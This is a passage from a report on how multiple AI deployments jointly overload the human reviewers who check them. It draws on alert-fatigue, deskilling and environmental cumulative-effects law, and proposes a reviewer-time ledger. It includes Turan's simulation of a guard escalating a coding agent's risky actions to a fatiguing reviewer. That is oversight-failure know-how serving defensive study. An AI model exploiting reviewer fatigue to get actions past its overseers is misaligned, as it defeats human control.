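Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests received more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who had set the agent to work counted as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counted as the author. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, this developer was the only person who examined the change. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

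Studies also disagree about the review effort per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests attract more comments but merge sooner, with differences too small to matter much in practice. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' changes.

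The clearest sign of strain is in human review of the heaviest contributors' changes. Bodkin and colleagues also examined 42 accounts that use automation and had at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but the share later dropped below 30%. It fell only to about 40% among projects that were active throughout the period, so part of the decline comes from a change in the mix of projects. Maintainers may also have good reason to let routine automated changes through without review.

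To explain such conflicts, Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to help analyze 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review. They concluded that AI's effect on review depends on the team's expertise and how it organizes the work. They built this theory from programmers' opinions and present it for others to test, but it suggests why an average over thousands of projects could hide the difference between teams that cope and teams that don't.

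### Fatigue from repeated alerts and approvals

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for much longer. Their record systems interrupt clinicians with warnings about drug interactions, allergies, overdue vaccines and much else. Each warning has a sensible reason behind it, but the same doctor or nurse has to read them all. In *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study, a hospital quality manager said staff could no longer follow up on alerts because so many software systems produced them.

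The alerts take little staff time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a count of 53,106 interruptive inpatient alerts a month at one large health system, which took about 71 hours of staff time. That is less than half of one full-time job, and just under five seconds per alert, which is rarely enough time to think about a drug interaction. Counting only reviewer-minutes would make this load look trivial, but the same paper cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts.

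*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for this. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much to read and can't pick out what matters. The other is desensitization, in which people respond less and less to the same alert as they get used to it. The study used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013.

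Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. At that rate, if clinicians who get three reminders a visit accept 20% of them, those who get four would accept 14% and those who get five about 10%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. But the number of patients or visits had no effect, and response to six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline. This is evidence that the reminders themselves overload clinicians, and evidence against desensitization or the amount of work as the explanation.

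The evidence on quantity is weaker than it looks because the study compared clinicians by their yearly totals, and a doctor with few visits a year can still have very busy days. The emergency department study followed the same physicians through busy and quiet periods and did find an effect. Acceptance rates are also as ambiguous as override rates, since some reminders should be dismissed.

Clinicians who received more drug alerts were more likely to accept the reminders, with acceptance almost doubling for each additional drug alert per visit. This result runs against any simple theory of overload, and it matters for AI deployments because they can also send different kinds of prompts to the same reader. However, the link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between clinicians, so it may reflect who those clinicians were.

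Later studies mostly agree that alerts are a burden, but they disagree on whether fewer alerts would help. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study, based partly on self-reports, in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses with fewer than 10. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81% of physicians said the number of alerts overwhelmed them and 55% admitted dismissing alerts unread. However, their prescribing did not change significantly when their hospital removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month. They may already have been ignoring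 those alerts, or they may have kept dismissing alerts out of habit after the number fell.

Low reported fatigue is not necessarily a good sign. One doctor in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue because the alerts were too poor to rely on. None of the doctors in that study used AI-based alerts, and Ancker and colleagues also studied conventional alerts. Approving a drafted letter differs from dismissing a pop-up because the reviewer has to read the letter to judge it. The hospital evidence is therefore most relevant to AI deployments that require frequent, brief approvals.

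### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how reviewer fatigue would affect oversight of an AI coding agent that must ask permission for risky actions. A program called a guard scores the risk of each proposed action, automatically allows those below a threshold, and escalates the rest to a person. The test set contains 125 actions, such as deleting files or installing software, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

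Turan assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, *n*, exceeds a capacity, *C*. After that,

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), but never less than 0.2.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would catch 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onward. The simulation then varies the guard's threshold and records the share of dangerous actions that get through.

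| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Harm let through at that share | Harm let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best policy escalates some actions but not all, and at every capacity in the table it is safer than sending everything to a person. If too few actions are escalated, the guard's own mistakes get through, while escalating everything tires the reviewer with harmless actions before the dangerous ones arrive.

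Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve. No human reviewers took part, and the benefit of escalating less follows from the assumption that reliability falls with load. The formula also leaves out recovery after a break. The percentages mean little outside the test, because the guard was weak on these hard cases and one person decided which actions counted as dangerous.

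Turan models one guard, but the table also suggests what a second deployment would do. Suppose another tool sends the same reviewer 15 approval requests first thing in the morning. Under Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have only 10 good reviews left for the coding agent. Even at its best setting, the agent's guard would let through 56% of the harm instead of 42%, although nobody had changed the agent or its guard.

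### Lower vigilance when errors are rare

People also miss things because they rarely see them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered displays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The task was visual and the volunteers were not professionals, so the figures won't carry over directly to reading insurance letters. But the experiment separates the effect of rarity from the effects of tiredness and lack of skill better than field data can.

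AI tools can lower vigilance further by being right most of the time. Spatola describes experiments in which AI systems that gave direct answers, instead of helping people think a question through, increased reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong advice, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The World Economic Forum commentary *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors in about 55% of the cases where automation failed or misled them, even though they had the information to notice the problem. Pilots in a simulator don't face the consequences of a real crash, and the commentary gives no comparable figure for pilots without automation.

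Adding a reliable AI tool could make a reviewer miss more of another tool's errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 invoices a day from one tool, and 5 contain an error. The company then adds a better tool that produces 400 summaries a day, one of which contains an error. The reviewer now checks 500 outputs with 6 errors, so the error rate has fallen from 5% to 1.2%. If vigilance depends on how often the reviewer finds an error, the reviewer will miss more of the invoice errors than before. Adding an unreliable tool could have the opposite effect and keep the reviewer alert. Neither effect would occur if people judge separately how far to trust each tool. An organization could test this by planting errors in the invoices before and after it introduces the summaries, and comparing how many the reviewer catches.

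### Loss of skill through disuse

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with unassisted examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

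Each doctor in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was over 27 years. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London observed in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this makes a real loss of skill within three months somewhat hard to believe. Osmani also noticed that the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centers introduced AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. If so, the study would be evidence of competition for time rather than lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or a change in the kind of patient could explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the difference remained.

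A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% afterward, a difference well within chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the tool, but the gain did not clearly persist after the clinics removed the tool.

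Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors on their days without AI during a period when they used it on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, but they had few examinations from some inexperienced doctors in the last phase, so they could have missed a modest change. The Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues is the closer match for an insurer that intends to keep its tools. Neither study measured whether doctors can spot the AI's mistakes, which is what an overseer has to do.

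Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) that tested skills closer to those of a reviewer. Programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, and those who had AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it. This failure to acquire a skill may matter more than forgetting one for an office that hires new staff after its AI tools arrive.

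Several deployments together could weaken an employee's judgment more than one would. An adjuster who no longer drafts letters still practices judgment when reading invoices and damage reports. Once separate tools handle all of these tasks, the adjuster gets no practice. The colonoscopy studies involved a single tool for a single task, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Fewer staff who know the work

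Checking tends to fall on the people who know the most. Xu and colleagues measured this in open-source projects owned by Microsoft after the preview release of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, in June 2021. Copilot officially supported only some programming languages at first, so the researchers compared how activity changed in projects that used supported languages with how it changed in the rest. Occasional contributors became much more productive, and the least active of them made 43.5% more code changes. Experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer code changes of their own.

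Xu and colleagues warn of a growing burden on a shrinking pool of experts, but they measured a shift in what experts do and did not count how many left. They also inferred exposure to Copilot from the programming language and did not observe who used it. The effect could be much larger today, because the Copilot of 2021 suggested lines of code, while current agents write whole programs.

A team can lose a scarce skill long before it runs short of people. Suppose only two of the insurer's six reviewers can read the original letters that the translation tool works on. Together they have 120 minutes a day, and checking the translations takes 80. If one leaves, the team loses a sixth of its time but half its capacity to check translations, and the remaining reviewer is 20 minutes short each day even with no invoices to check. Hiring a replacement does not solve this right away. Bodkin and colleagues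 consider two months a reasonable time for an AI research team to regain its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves.

Losses of skill and staff also make the queue longer. If 9 outputs arrive an hour and a reviewer can check 10, each output spends an average of one hour waiting and being checked. If a less practiced replacement is 4% slower and can check only 9.6 an hour, that average rises by two thirds, to an hour and 40 minutes.

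### How effects combine

Ecologists who study several pressures on one habitat recognize antagonistic effects, in which the pressures partly cancel or overlap, as well as the additive, synergistic and threshold patterns that Šucha distinguishes. If one tool alone lowers a team's catch rate by 4 percentage points and another alone lowers it by 6, a combined loss of 10 points is additive, 15 is synergistic and 7 is antagonistic.

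The additive rule is the most convenient. Halpern and colleagues (2008), in *A Global Map of Human Impact on Marine Ecosystems*, applied it to the whole ocean in squares of one kilometer. For each square they calculated

impact = sum of (pressure × habitat × vulnerability) over every combination of pressure and habitat.

Pressure is the intensity of one human activity, such as a type of fishing, on a scale from 0 to 1. Habitat is 1 if a type of ecosystem, such as a coral reef, is present in the square and 0 if not. Vulnerability is a weight, based on expert judgment, for how badly that activity harms that ecosystem. The map covered 17 pressures and 20 ecosystems.

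An organization could adapt the index by treating deployments as the pressures and teams as the habitats. The invoice reader takes up 25% of the claims team's 360 minutes and the translation tool 22%. If the insurer gives invoices a vulnerability of 1, and translations 3 because so few people can check them, the scores are 0.25 and 0.67. Translations then rank as the greater threat even though they take fewer minutes. But the result depends heavily on the weights, which are invented here, and a score of 0.67 does not correspond to any number of missed errors.

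The combined effect of several pressures often differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (Crain, Kroeker and Halpern, 2008) reviewed 171 experiments that exposed marine life to two or more pressures. The effects were additive in 26% of cases, synergistic (greater than the sum) in 36% and antagonistic (less than the sum) in 38%. Where researchers had added a third pressure, the interaction changed in two thirds of cases and synergies became twice as common. These percentages can't be used to estimate effects on office workers, but they show that an assessor needs a reason to assume simple addition, even in a field with far more experiments than AI oversight has.

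The label can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. In the clinic example, where each extra reminder cuts acceptance by 30%, the first lowers it by 6 percentage points and the second by about 4. The effect is therefore antagonistic when measured in percentage points, even though every reminder reduces acceptance by the same proportion. An assessor should choose the scale before looking at the results.

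For the five routes, the following rules seem the most plausible.

| Route | Most plausible rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for time | Minutes add up, but delay rises ever more steeply and has no limit at full capacity | Queue arithmetic |
| Repeated alerts and approvals | Each prompt reduces the response by a similar proportion, or attention holds until a threshold | Ancker and colleagues for the proportion; Turan's assumption for the threshold |
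| Rare errors | Synergistic or antagonistic, depending on how often the new tool is wrong | Inference from visual search experiments |
| Loss of skill | Threshold, reached when staff no longer do any of the work themselves | Conjecture |
| Fewer knowledgeable staff | A separate threshold for each scarce skill | Arithmetic of who can check what |

No study in this section measured the combined effect of AI tools by varying how many a team had to check. The clinic study comes closest, with two types of alert, but these were not AI outputs and were not randomly assigned to clinicians. For all five routes, the effect of several AI tools at once is therefore inferred from single tools, conventional alerts or arithmetic. The arithmetic of reviewing time is the safest part, and much more certain than how reviewers respond when time is short.

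In principle, an insurer could run the missing experiment by planting errors among the invoices and measuring the catch rate on four kinds of day: when reviewers check only invoices, when they also check translations, when they also check damage summaries, and when they check all three. The effect is synergistic if adding both tasks lowers the catch rate by more than the sum of the drops from adding each task alone. Measuring this takes a lot of data. With a catch rate of about 75% and 400 planted errors for each kind of day, the estimate of the interaction would still have a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points. At five planted errors a day, collecting all 1,600 would take 320 working days, and the insurer would probably replace at least one of the tools in that time.

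Reid and colleagues suggest a comparison that takes less effort. Reviewers, or other qualified people, first judge a set of past cases with enough time and resources. The organization then counts how many of the same faults its overseers catch under their normal load. The difference estimates how much all the deployments together reduce fault detection, though it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

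## Deciding which deployments, reviewers and periods to count

Any measure of a combined effect depends on what it counts. The insurer will miss whatever other departments send to the same reviewers if it counts only the tools that its claims department bought, and it will miss the heavier load in the week after a storm if it averages over a year. Environmental assessors have faced the same choices for decades, and courts have ruled on several of them.

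The usual advice is to draw the boundary around what is affected rather than around the project. In its 1997 handbook for federal agencies, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, the Council on Environmental Quality tells assessors to consider each affected resource on its own scale of space and time, because effects rarely stop at administrative borders. California's transport department, Caltrans, likewise suggests thinking about the health of the resource. For example, an assessor who starts from a new road would ask how far its noise and dust will travel. If she started from a marsh instead, she would ask about everything that drains into it, and might find that a farm nobody had mentioned matters more than the road. The handbook's first chapter gives examples in which no single decision looks important, such as wetlands that shrink with each permit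 to dredge and fill.

An ordinary impact assessment may treat other activities as part of the existing conditions. *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts* (Nelson and Shirley, 2022) points out that a cumulative assessment identifies them separately, which reveals more ways to reduce the harm. For the insurer, a list of the tools that keep the claims team busy is much more useful than a note that the team is already busy.

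*The challenges and opportunities in cumulative effects assessment* (2016) compared practice in California, British Columbia, Queensland and New Zealand, and found that assessors chose different scales because they defined an impact differently. An organization should therefore write down which deployments, reviewers and periods it will count before it adds anything up, so that nobody can adjust these choices after seeing the total.

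### Starting from the reviewers

The assessor starts with a group of reviewers. One workable test, though not an established one, is that two people belong in the same group if one could take over the other's checks at short notice, even if they report to different managers. For each kind of output that reaches the group, the assessor then asks which tool produced it, which department runs that tool, and whether another tool supplied the input. For example, an insurer's damage summaries might depend on a tool that sorts photographs, and the claims team that checks the summaries may end up correcting that tool's mistakes too.

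This approach reveals when deployments rely on the same specialists. The two reviewers who can read the original letters already spend 80 of their combined 120 minutes a day on the claims department's translation tool. If the complaints department introduces its own translation tool and sends them 12 letters a day at 4 minutes each, the two tools together will need 128 minutes, 8 more than the pair has. The claims committee would know only about the tool that takes two thirds of the pair's time, and the complaints department would know only about the one that takes 40%.

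Hiring general staff would not solve this. With two more reviewers, the team would have 480 minutes a day for a total load of 468, which appears to fit. To find the hidden shortage, the insurer can apply the following condition to every possible set of checking tasks:

minutes the set needs ≤ minutes available from everyone who can do at least one task in it.

The work can be shared out so that the minutes suffice if and only if the condition holds for every set of tasks, which is a standard result in the mathematics of matching workers to jobs. The insurer meets the condition for all tasks together, which need 468 of the 480 available minutes, but not for translations, which need 128 minutes when only 120 are available. In practice, the sets most worth testing are those that few people can handle. The condition covers only time and ignores delays from work arriving irregularly.

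A boundary can therefore be too wide, since spare time among people who can't read the letters doesn't help those who can. It can also be too narrow, as in *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990), where the California Court of Appeal faulted a city's study of a proposed coal-fired power plant. The city had agreed to consider air pollution from energy projects across the whole San Joaquin Valley air basin, but its study covered only the middle of the valley and listed 30 projects there. The state attorney general's office pointed to about 116 planned across the valley.

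The court could not tell whether the missing projects would have made the problem look worse, but it ruled against the city because the data were available and excusing the omission would let an agency avoid criticism by leaving information out. It asked whether including the other projects was reasonable and practical, and whether leaving them out understated the problem. An organization could use the same test to decide how far upstream to trace. A manager who could have learned of another department's tool by asking the reviewers has little excuse for omitting it.

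### What AI inventories leave out

Inventories of AI systems usually have one entry for each system or use. US federal agencies, for example, publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. Under the Office of Management and Budget's 2024 template, agencies described each use's purpose, outputs and stage of development. For uses that could affect people's rights or safety, they also stated whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. The template had no field for who reviews the outputs or how long the review takes, so a reader can't tell whether ten of an agency's AI uses depend on the same three people. Three more fields would be enough for a first estimate: the group that checks the outputs, the number of outputs on a busy day, and the minutes per check.

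Even with those fields, an inventory will miss some of the work. A vendor may add an AI feature to software the organization already owns, in which case nobody submits a request for a new tool. If the insurer's email program begins to summarize long messages after an update, adjusters may start checking the summaries against the originals. The insurer can find such features by asking vendors to announce them in advance or by asking reviewers what has changed.

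Some AI-generated material comes from outside the organization. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every AI agent, systems in which several organizations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. The insurer can switch off its own invoice reader, but it can't switch off the AI a repair shop uses to write invoices or a claimant's AI agent that sends five letters a day. These aren't the insurer's deployments, but if the team spends 40 minutes a day checking this material, it has 40 fewer minutes for the insurer's own tools. The California guidelines quoted in *Kings County* similarly call for a list that includes projects outside the agency's control.

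Unregistered use by staff is harder to trace. An adjuster may paste a claim into a public chatbot and pass the draft to a colleague, who checks it without knowing where it came from. The insurer can ask reviewers to keep a diary for a week, noting what they checked, how long it took and who sent it. If the inventory implies 420 minutes of checking a day and the diaries show 465, the other 45 come from unlisted sources or from checks that take longer than expected. The diaries will still undercount if colleagues hide their use of AI for fear of punishment, so the insurer would do better to promise not to punish anyone who discloses it.

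### Counting planned deployments

The total should also include "reasonably foreseeable" tools. An assessor who ignores them could approve several in the same month, each as if the others didn't exist. But a list of every tool anyone has suggested would be too long to use.

California courts have developed a usable way to decide which future projects to count. In a 1984 case discussed in *Kings County*, San Francisco had ignored planned high-rise buildings whose applications were already under review. The court objected that the city knew about these buildings but didn't consider them. *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency*, a 2002 Court of Appeal decision, gives a fuller list of likely future projects, which includes those with an application on file, those in an adopted plan, later phases of an approved project, and public projects with money in the budget.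 The court accepted these categories but struck down wording that let an agency pick one and ignore the rest.

For AI tools, the equivalents would be a purchase request, an entry in the approved technology plan, a pilot with a date for wider use, and a contract with funding set aside. A manager's remark that a chatbot might help one day would not count. Some planned tools will never be deployed, so the insurer could calculate the total with and without the ones that still lack final approval.

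### Splitting one project into several

Suppose the insurer requires a full assessment only for tools that need more than 60 reviewer-minutes a day. A claims assistant that needs 200 would have to be assessed. But the project team might submit it as four modules of 50 minutes each, which read the claim, look up the policy, estimate the payment and draft the letter. None of them would need a full assessment, although the reviewers would have just as much to check. The team may not be trying to evade the rule, since developers often deliver software in stages.

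Environmental lawyers call this segmentation. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025), a commentary by law professors, gives the example of a highway that an agency divides into phases to avoid review. In *Kings County*, a less obvious case, the study of a power plant considered emissions from the site separately from those of the trucks or trains that would bring its coal. The court held that California law covers the whole project, and that nobody can avoid it by "chopping up a proposed project into bite-size pieces".

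AI tools also create work outside the approval screen. Checking the output of the insurer's invoice reader takes 90 minutes a day. Reviewers may spend another 30 minutes correcting rejected results and phoning repair shops about them. That time belongs in the tool's review load too. An estimate based only on the approval screen would miss a quarter of the total.

US federal law has recently become more permissive. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court interpreted the act narrowly in an 8–0 decision (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board's study ran to more than 3,600 pages, but the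 D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it hadn't sufficiently considered the extra oil drilling at one end of the railway and refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

According to Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, agencies no longer need to analyze the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or of separate projects that lie outside their authority and that third parties would start. They may still have to consider distant effects of the project itself, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downstream. Courts will largely defer to agencies on where to draw what the Supreme Court called a "manageable line", a phrase Zeeh (2026) also highlights in *NEPA Declawed*. Agencies may study more than the minimum.

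The drilling and refining would have been consequences of the railway, whereas cumulative effects arise when separate projects burden the same resource. The decision did not settle whether agencies must study cumulative effects. Kranz and Perls think the Court's emphasis on the proposed project puts that requirement in doubt, especially since the Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn its NEPA regulations. Orrick's *CEQ Issues Final Rule Eliminating NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the withdrawal became final in January 2026.

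The Court left an exception for projects so interrelated and close in time and place that they are effectively one. Legal Planet considers an exception necessary to prevent rampant segmentation, but finds the Court's version confusing. The Court's example was a ski resort and the housing likely to follow it. The housing would have stood on private land under state and local control, so it does not fit the Court's own description of a single project within the agency's authority. Legal Planet also rejects the idea that a separate project necessarily breaks the chain of cause and effect. A landlord who refuses to repair a lock may be liable for a break-in that someone else later commits.

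An insurer that copied the federal minimum could approve its translation tool after studying only that tool's 80 minutes. But the Court's reasons mostly don't apply inside a company. The Board had no authority over oil drilling, whereas the insurer controls all four of its tools. The Court also expected other agencies to review the separate projects, though Kranz and Perls say it gave no evidence for this. At the insurer, no other body is likely to add up the claims team's work. The four tools are also close in time and place, so they might count as one project even under the Court's exception.

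### Days, seasons and years

The choice of period can hide an overload as effectively as the choice of tools. The D.C. Circuit considered this in *Friends of the Earth v. EPA* (2006), a case about total maximum daily loads for the Anacostia River in Washington. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved a yearly limit on pollutants that use up oxygen and a seasonal limit on those that make the water murky, but no daily limit on either.

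The EPA argued that such pollutants do their damage slowly, so a river can tolerate a large discharge on one day if the total for the year or season stays low. The court called this a reasonable policy argument but said the statute required daily limits: "Daily means daily, nothing else." The EPA could change its own 1978 regulation, which had declared all pollutants suitable for daily limits, if it considered some unsuitable. In 2001, another federal appeals court had found the literal reading absurd for pollutants that limits over a different period would control better.

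Earthjustice represented Friends of the Earth, the winning side, and its *Court Ruling Calls for Stronger Daily Pollution Limits into Anacostia River* gives the practical objection to long averages, which is that short peaks in pollution cause fish kills and unsafe levels of bacteria. Many of the peaks come with heavy storms, when old sewers that carry both rainwater and sewage overflow into the river. The local water authority argued that daily limits would force it to build separate pipes at prohibitive cost, but the court found no evidence that the limits had to be low enough to require this.

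Storms could have a similar effect on the insurer's claims team. In this example, the team works 250 days a year, and 50 of those days follow bad weather.

| | Days per year | Review load (minutes per day) | Time available (minutes per day) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet days | 200 | 300 | 360 | 60 minutes spare |
| Days after storms | 50 | 560 | 360 | 200 minutes short |
| Annual average | 250 | 352 | 360 | 8 minutes spare |

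The team can fall behind even if its average workload over the year is just within its capacity. If the busy days come in runs of ten, each run leaves a backlog of 2,000 minutes. The team has 60 spare minutes on a quiet day, so clearing the backlog takes 34 of the 40 quiet days before the next run. The team would end 43 of every 50 working days with unfinished checks, or would keep up only by checking less carefully.

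The court's decision rested on the wording of a statute, so it doesn't prove that a daily limit is best for every pollutant or every office. For review work, a sensible averaging period is no longer than the outputs can safely wait. If a reply must go out the same day, the insurer should compare load and capacity day by day, or even separately for mornings and afternoons. A weekly average is enough for a translation that can wait a week.

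The EPA's argument about slow damage does apply to reviewers' loss of skill, which a daily count would miss. The insurer therefore needs to measure reviewers' time over a short period and their skill over a much longer one.

### Small contributors and screening thresholds

Regulators often set a screening threshold and exempt projects with smaller effects from assessment. Projects that each fall below the threshold can still have a large combined effect. For example, the insurer might exempt any tool that takes less than 10% of the claims team's 360 minutes. Eleven tools at 35 minutes each would then take 385 minutes, more than the team has, and the insurer would assess none of them.

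The EPA's rules on fine particles had this fault. Under the Clean Air Act, anyone who wants to build a large new source of pollution in an area that meets the air standards must first show that it won't cause or contribute to a violation. In 2010 the agency adopted "significant impact levels", which EPA (2013) describes as screening tools for this purpose. If a source's own effect was below the level, its owner did not have to study the combined effect of that source and others.

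The environmental group Sierra Club challenged the rule in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), again before the D.C. Circuit. The 24-hour standard for fine particles was 35 micrograms per cubic meter, and the significant impact level was 1.2. A plant that added 1 microgram to air already at 35 would push it over the standard but be exempt from the combined study. Sierra Club also pointed out that an unlimited number of sources, each below the level, could together cause a violation.

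The EPA conceded that its rule was flawed because the text did not let permit authorities demand a combined study when a small source might cause a violation, as the agency had intended. The court struck out the exemption and sent it back to the agency, without deciding whether the EPA could set significant impact levels at all. The court noted that the law requires proof before construction, in response to an industry group's argument that states could correct violations afterward. The EPA issued new guidance on significant impact levels in 2018, which Sierra Club also challenged in its *Petitioner's Opening Brief* (2019).

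The 2013 ruling also struck down a related exemption, which spared small sources from collecting up to a year of data on existing air quality. For AI tools, the corresponding data would show how much time reviewers have left. That figure is necessary even for a small tool, because without it nobody can tell whether the few minutes of review time the tool takes up matter.

The exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act depends on the kind of task a system performs. It doesn't refer to the reviewers' workload, whereas the air rule at least measured each source's effect on the shared air. A recruitment department could therefore add a tenth form-sorting tool on the same terms as the first.

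Comparing a new contributor with the existing total is even less reliable. In *Kings County*, where ozone already exceeded the air standard, the study concluded that the plant's emissions were insignificant because they were tiny compared with the county's total. The court called this the "ratio" theory and rejected it because a project would then matter less as the overall problem got worse.

California's Resources Agency later wrote a similar idea into its guidelines, under which a project's contribution was negligible if conditions would be essentially the same with or without it. In *Communities for a Better Environment*, the court struck down this exemption too. It cited an earlier case in which a study had dismissed about 3 extra decibels of traffic noise because the existing noise, at 72 decibels, already exceeded the recommended maximum of 70. The court held that the threshold for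 treating a new contribution as significant falls as the existing problem gets worse, but it also said that one additional molecule of pollution is not automatically significant.

The following table compares three ways of screening a tool that needs 12 reviewer-minutes a day, when the claims team has 360.

| Existing load (minutes) | Fixed threshold of 36 minutes | New tool's share of the total load | New tool's share of the spare time |
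|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Exempt | 10.7% | 4.6% |
| 250 | Exempt | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| 355 | Exempt | 3.3% | 240% |

The fixed threshold gives the same result in every row, while the tool's share of the total is smallest when the team has the least spare time. Only the tool's share of spare time rises as the team gets busier, which makes that measure the closest to the principle in *Communities for a Better Environment*.

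A reasonable objection to this principle is that the need for a study would then depend on other people's projects instead of the one under review. An earlier California decision had quoted a legal treatise that made this objection. The court answered that the statute requires agencies to look at the project and its neighbors together. The department that proposes the twelve-minute tool might similarly complain that larger tools escaped assessment because they came first. That complaint is stronger if an assessment leads automatically to rejection, and weaker if the organization can respond by reducing the load from an older tool.

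### The cost of assessing everything

A full assessment would itself use up review time. If a test plants 400 errors and reviewers spend the planned 76 seconds on each, the checking alone takes more than 500 reviewer-minutes, not counting meetings. The twelve-minute tool needs that much checking in 42 working days. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Seven County*. In its opinion, excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, the Court said that NEPA aims to inform agencies' decisions, not to paralyze them, and noted that construction of the railway had not begun more than three years after the Board approved it.

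The D.C. Circuit's approach to exemptions for trivial matters suggests when an organization can skip a full study of a deployment. An agency may generally exempt a case when regulating it would achieve little or nothing, but not merely because it thinks the costs outweigh a real benefit. A full study of a tool that takes twelve minutes of the claims team's time would probably reveal nothing that affects the decision if the team has 260 minutes to spare, but it could prevent an overload if the team has only five.

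An organization could therefore require a short entry in a shared ledger for every tool, and a full assessment only when the group that checks the tool has little spare time. The entry would name the tool, its start date and the group, and would estimate the outputs on a busy day, the share that need review, and the minutes per check. The person proposing the tool could complete it in perhaps ten minutes. The ledger would add up each group's checking time, including for planned tools, and subtract it from the time the group has available.

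Suppose the insurer requires a full assessment whenever a new tool would leave less than 72 minutes (20%) of the team's time unused. The drafting tool would leave 210 minutes and the invoice reader 120, so both would need only a ledger entry. The damage summarizer would leave 20 minutes and trigger an assessment, one tool before the team runs out of time. If the insurer had already ordered the translation tool when it considered the invoice reader, only 40 minutes would have been left, and the invoice reader would have triggered the assessment.

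The ledger also reduces the benefit of splitting a tool into modules, because four modules at 50 minutes each add up to the same 200 minutes as the single tool. The first modules might still pass without an assessment while reviewers have plenty of spare time, so an assessment triggered by a later module should also cover the earlier ones.

To avoid the flaw in the EPA's rule, the committee should be able to require a full assessment even when the ledger shows ample time. It might require one for a tool whose errors are hard to spot, or for one that would take over the last task in which staff practice a skill. Reviewers should also be able to request an assessment, since they may notice a problem before it appears in the figures.

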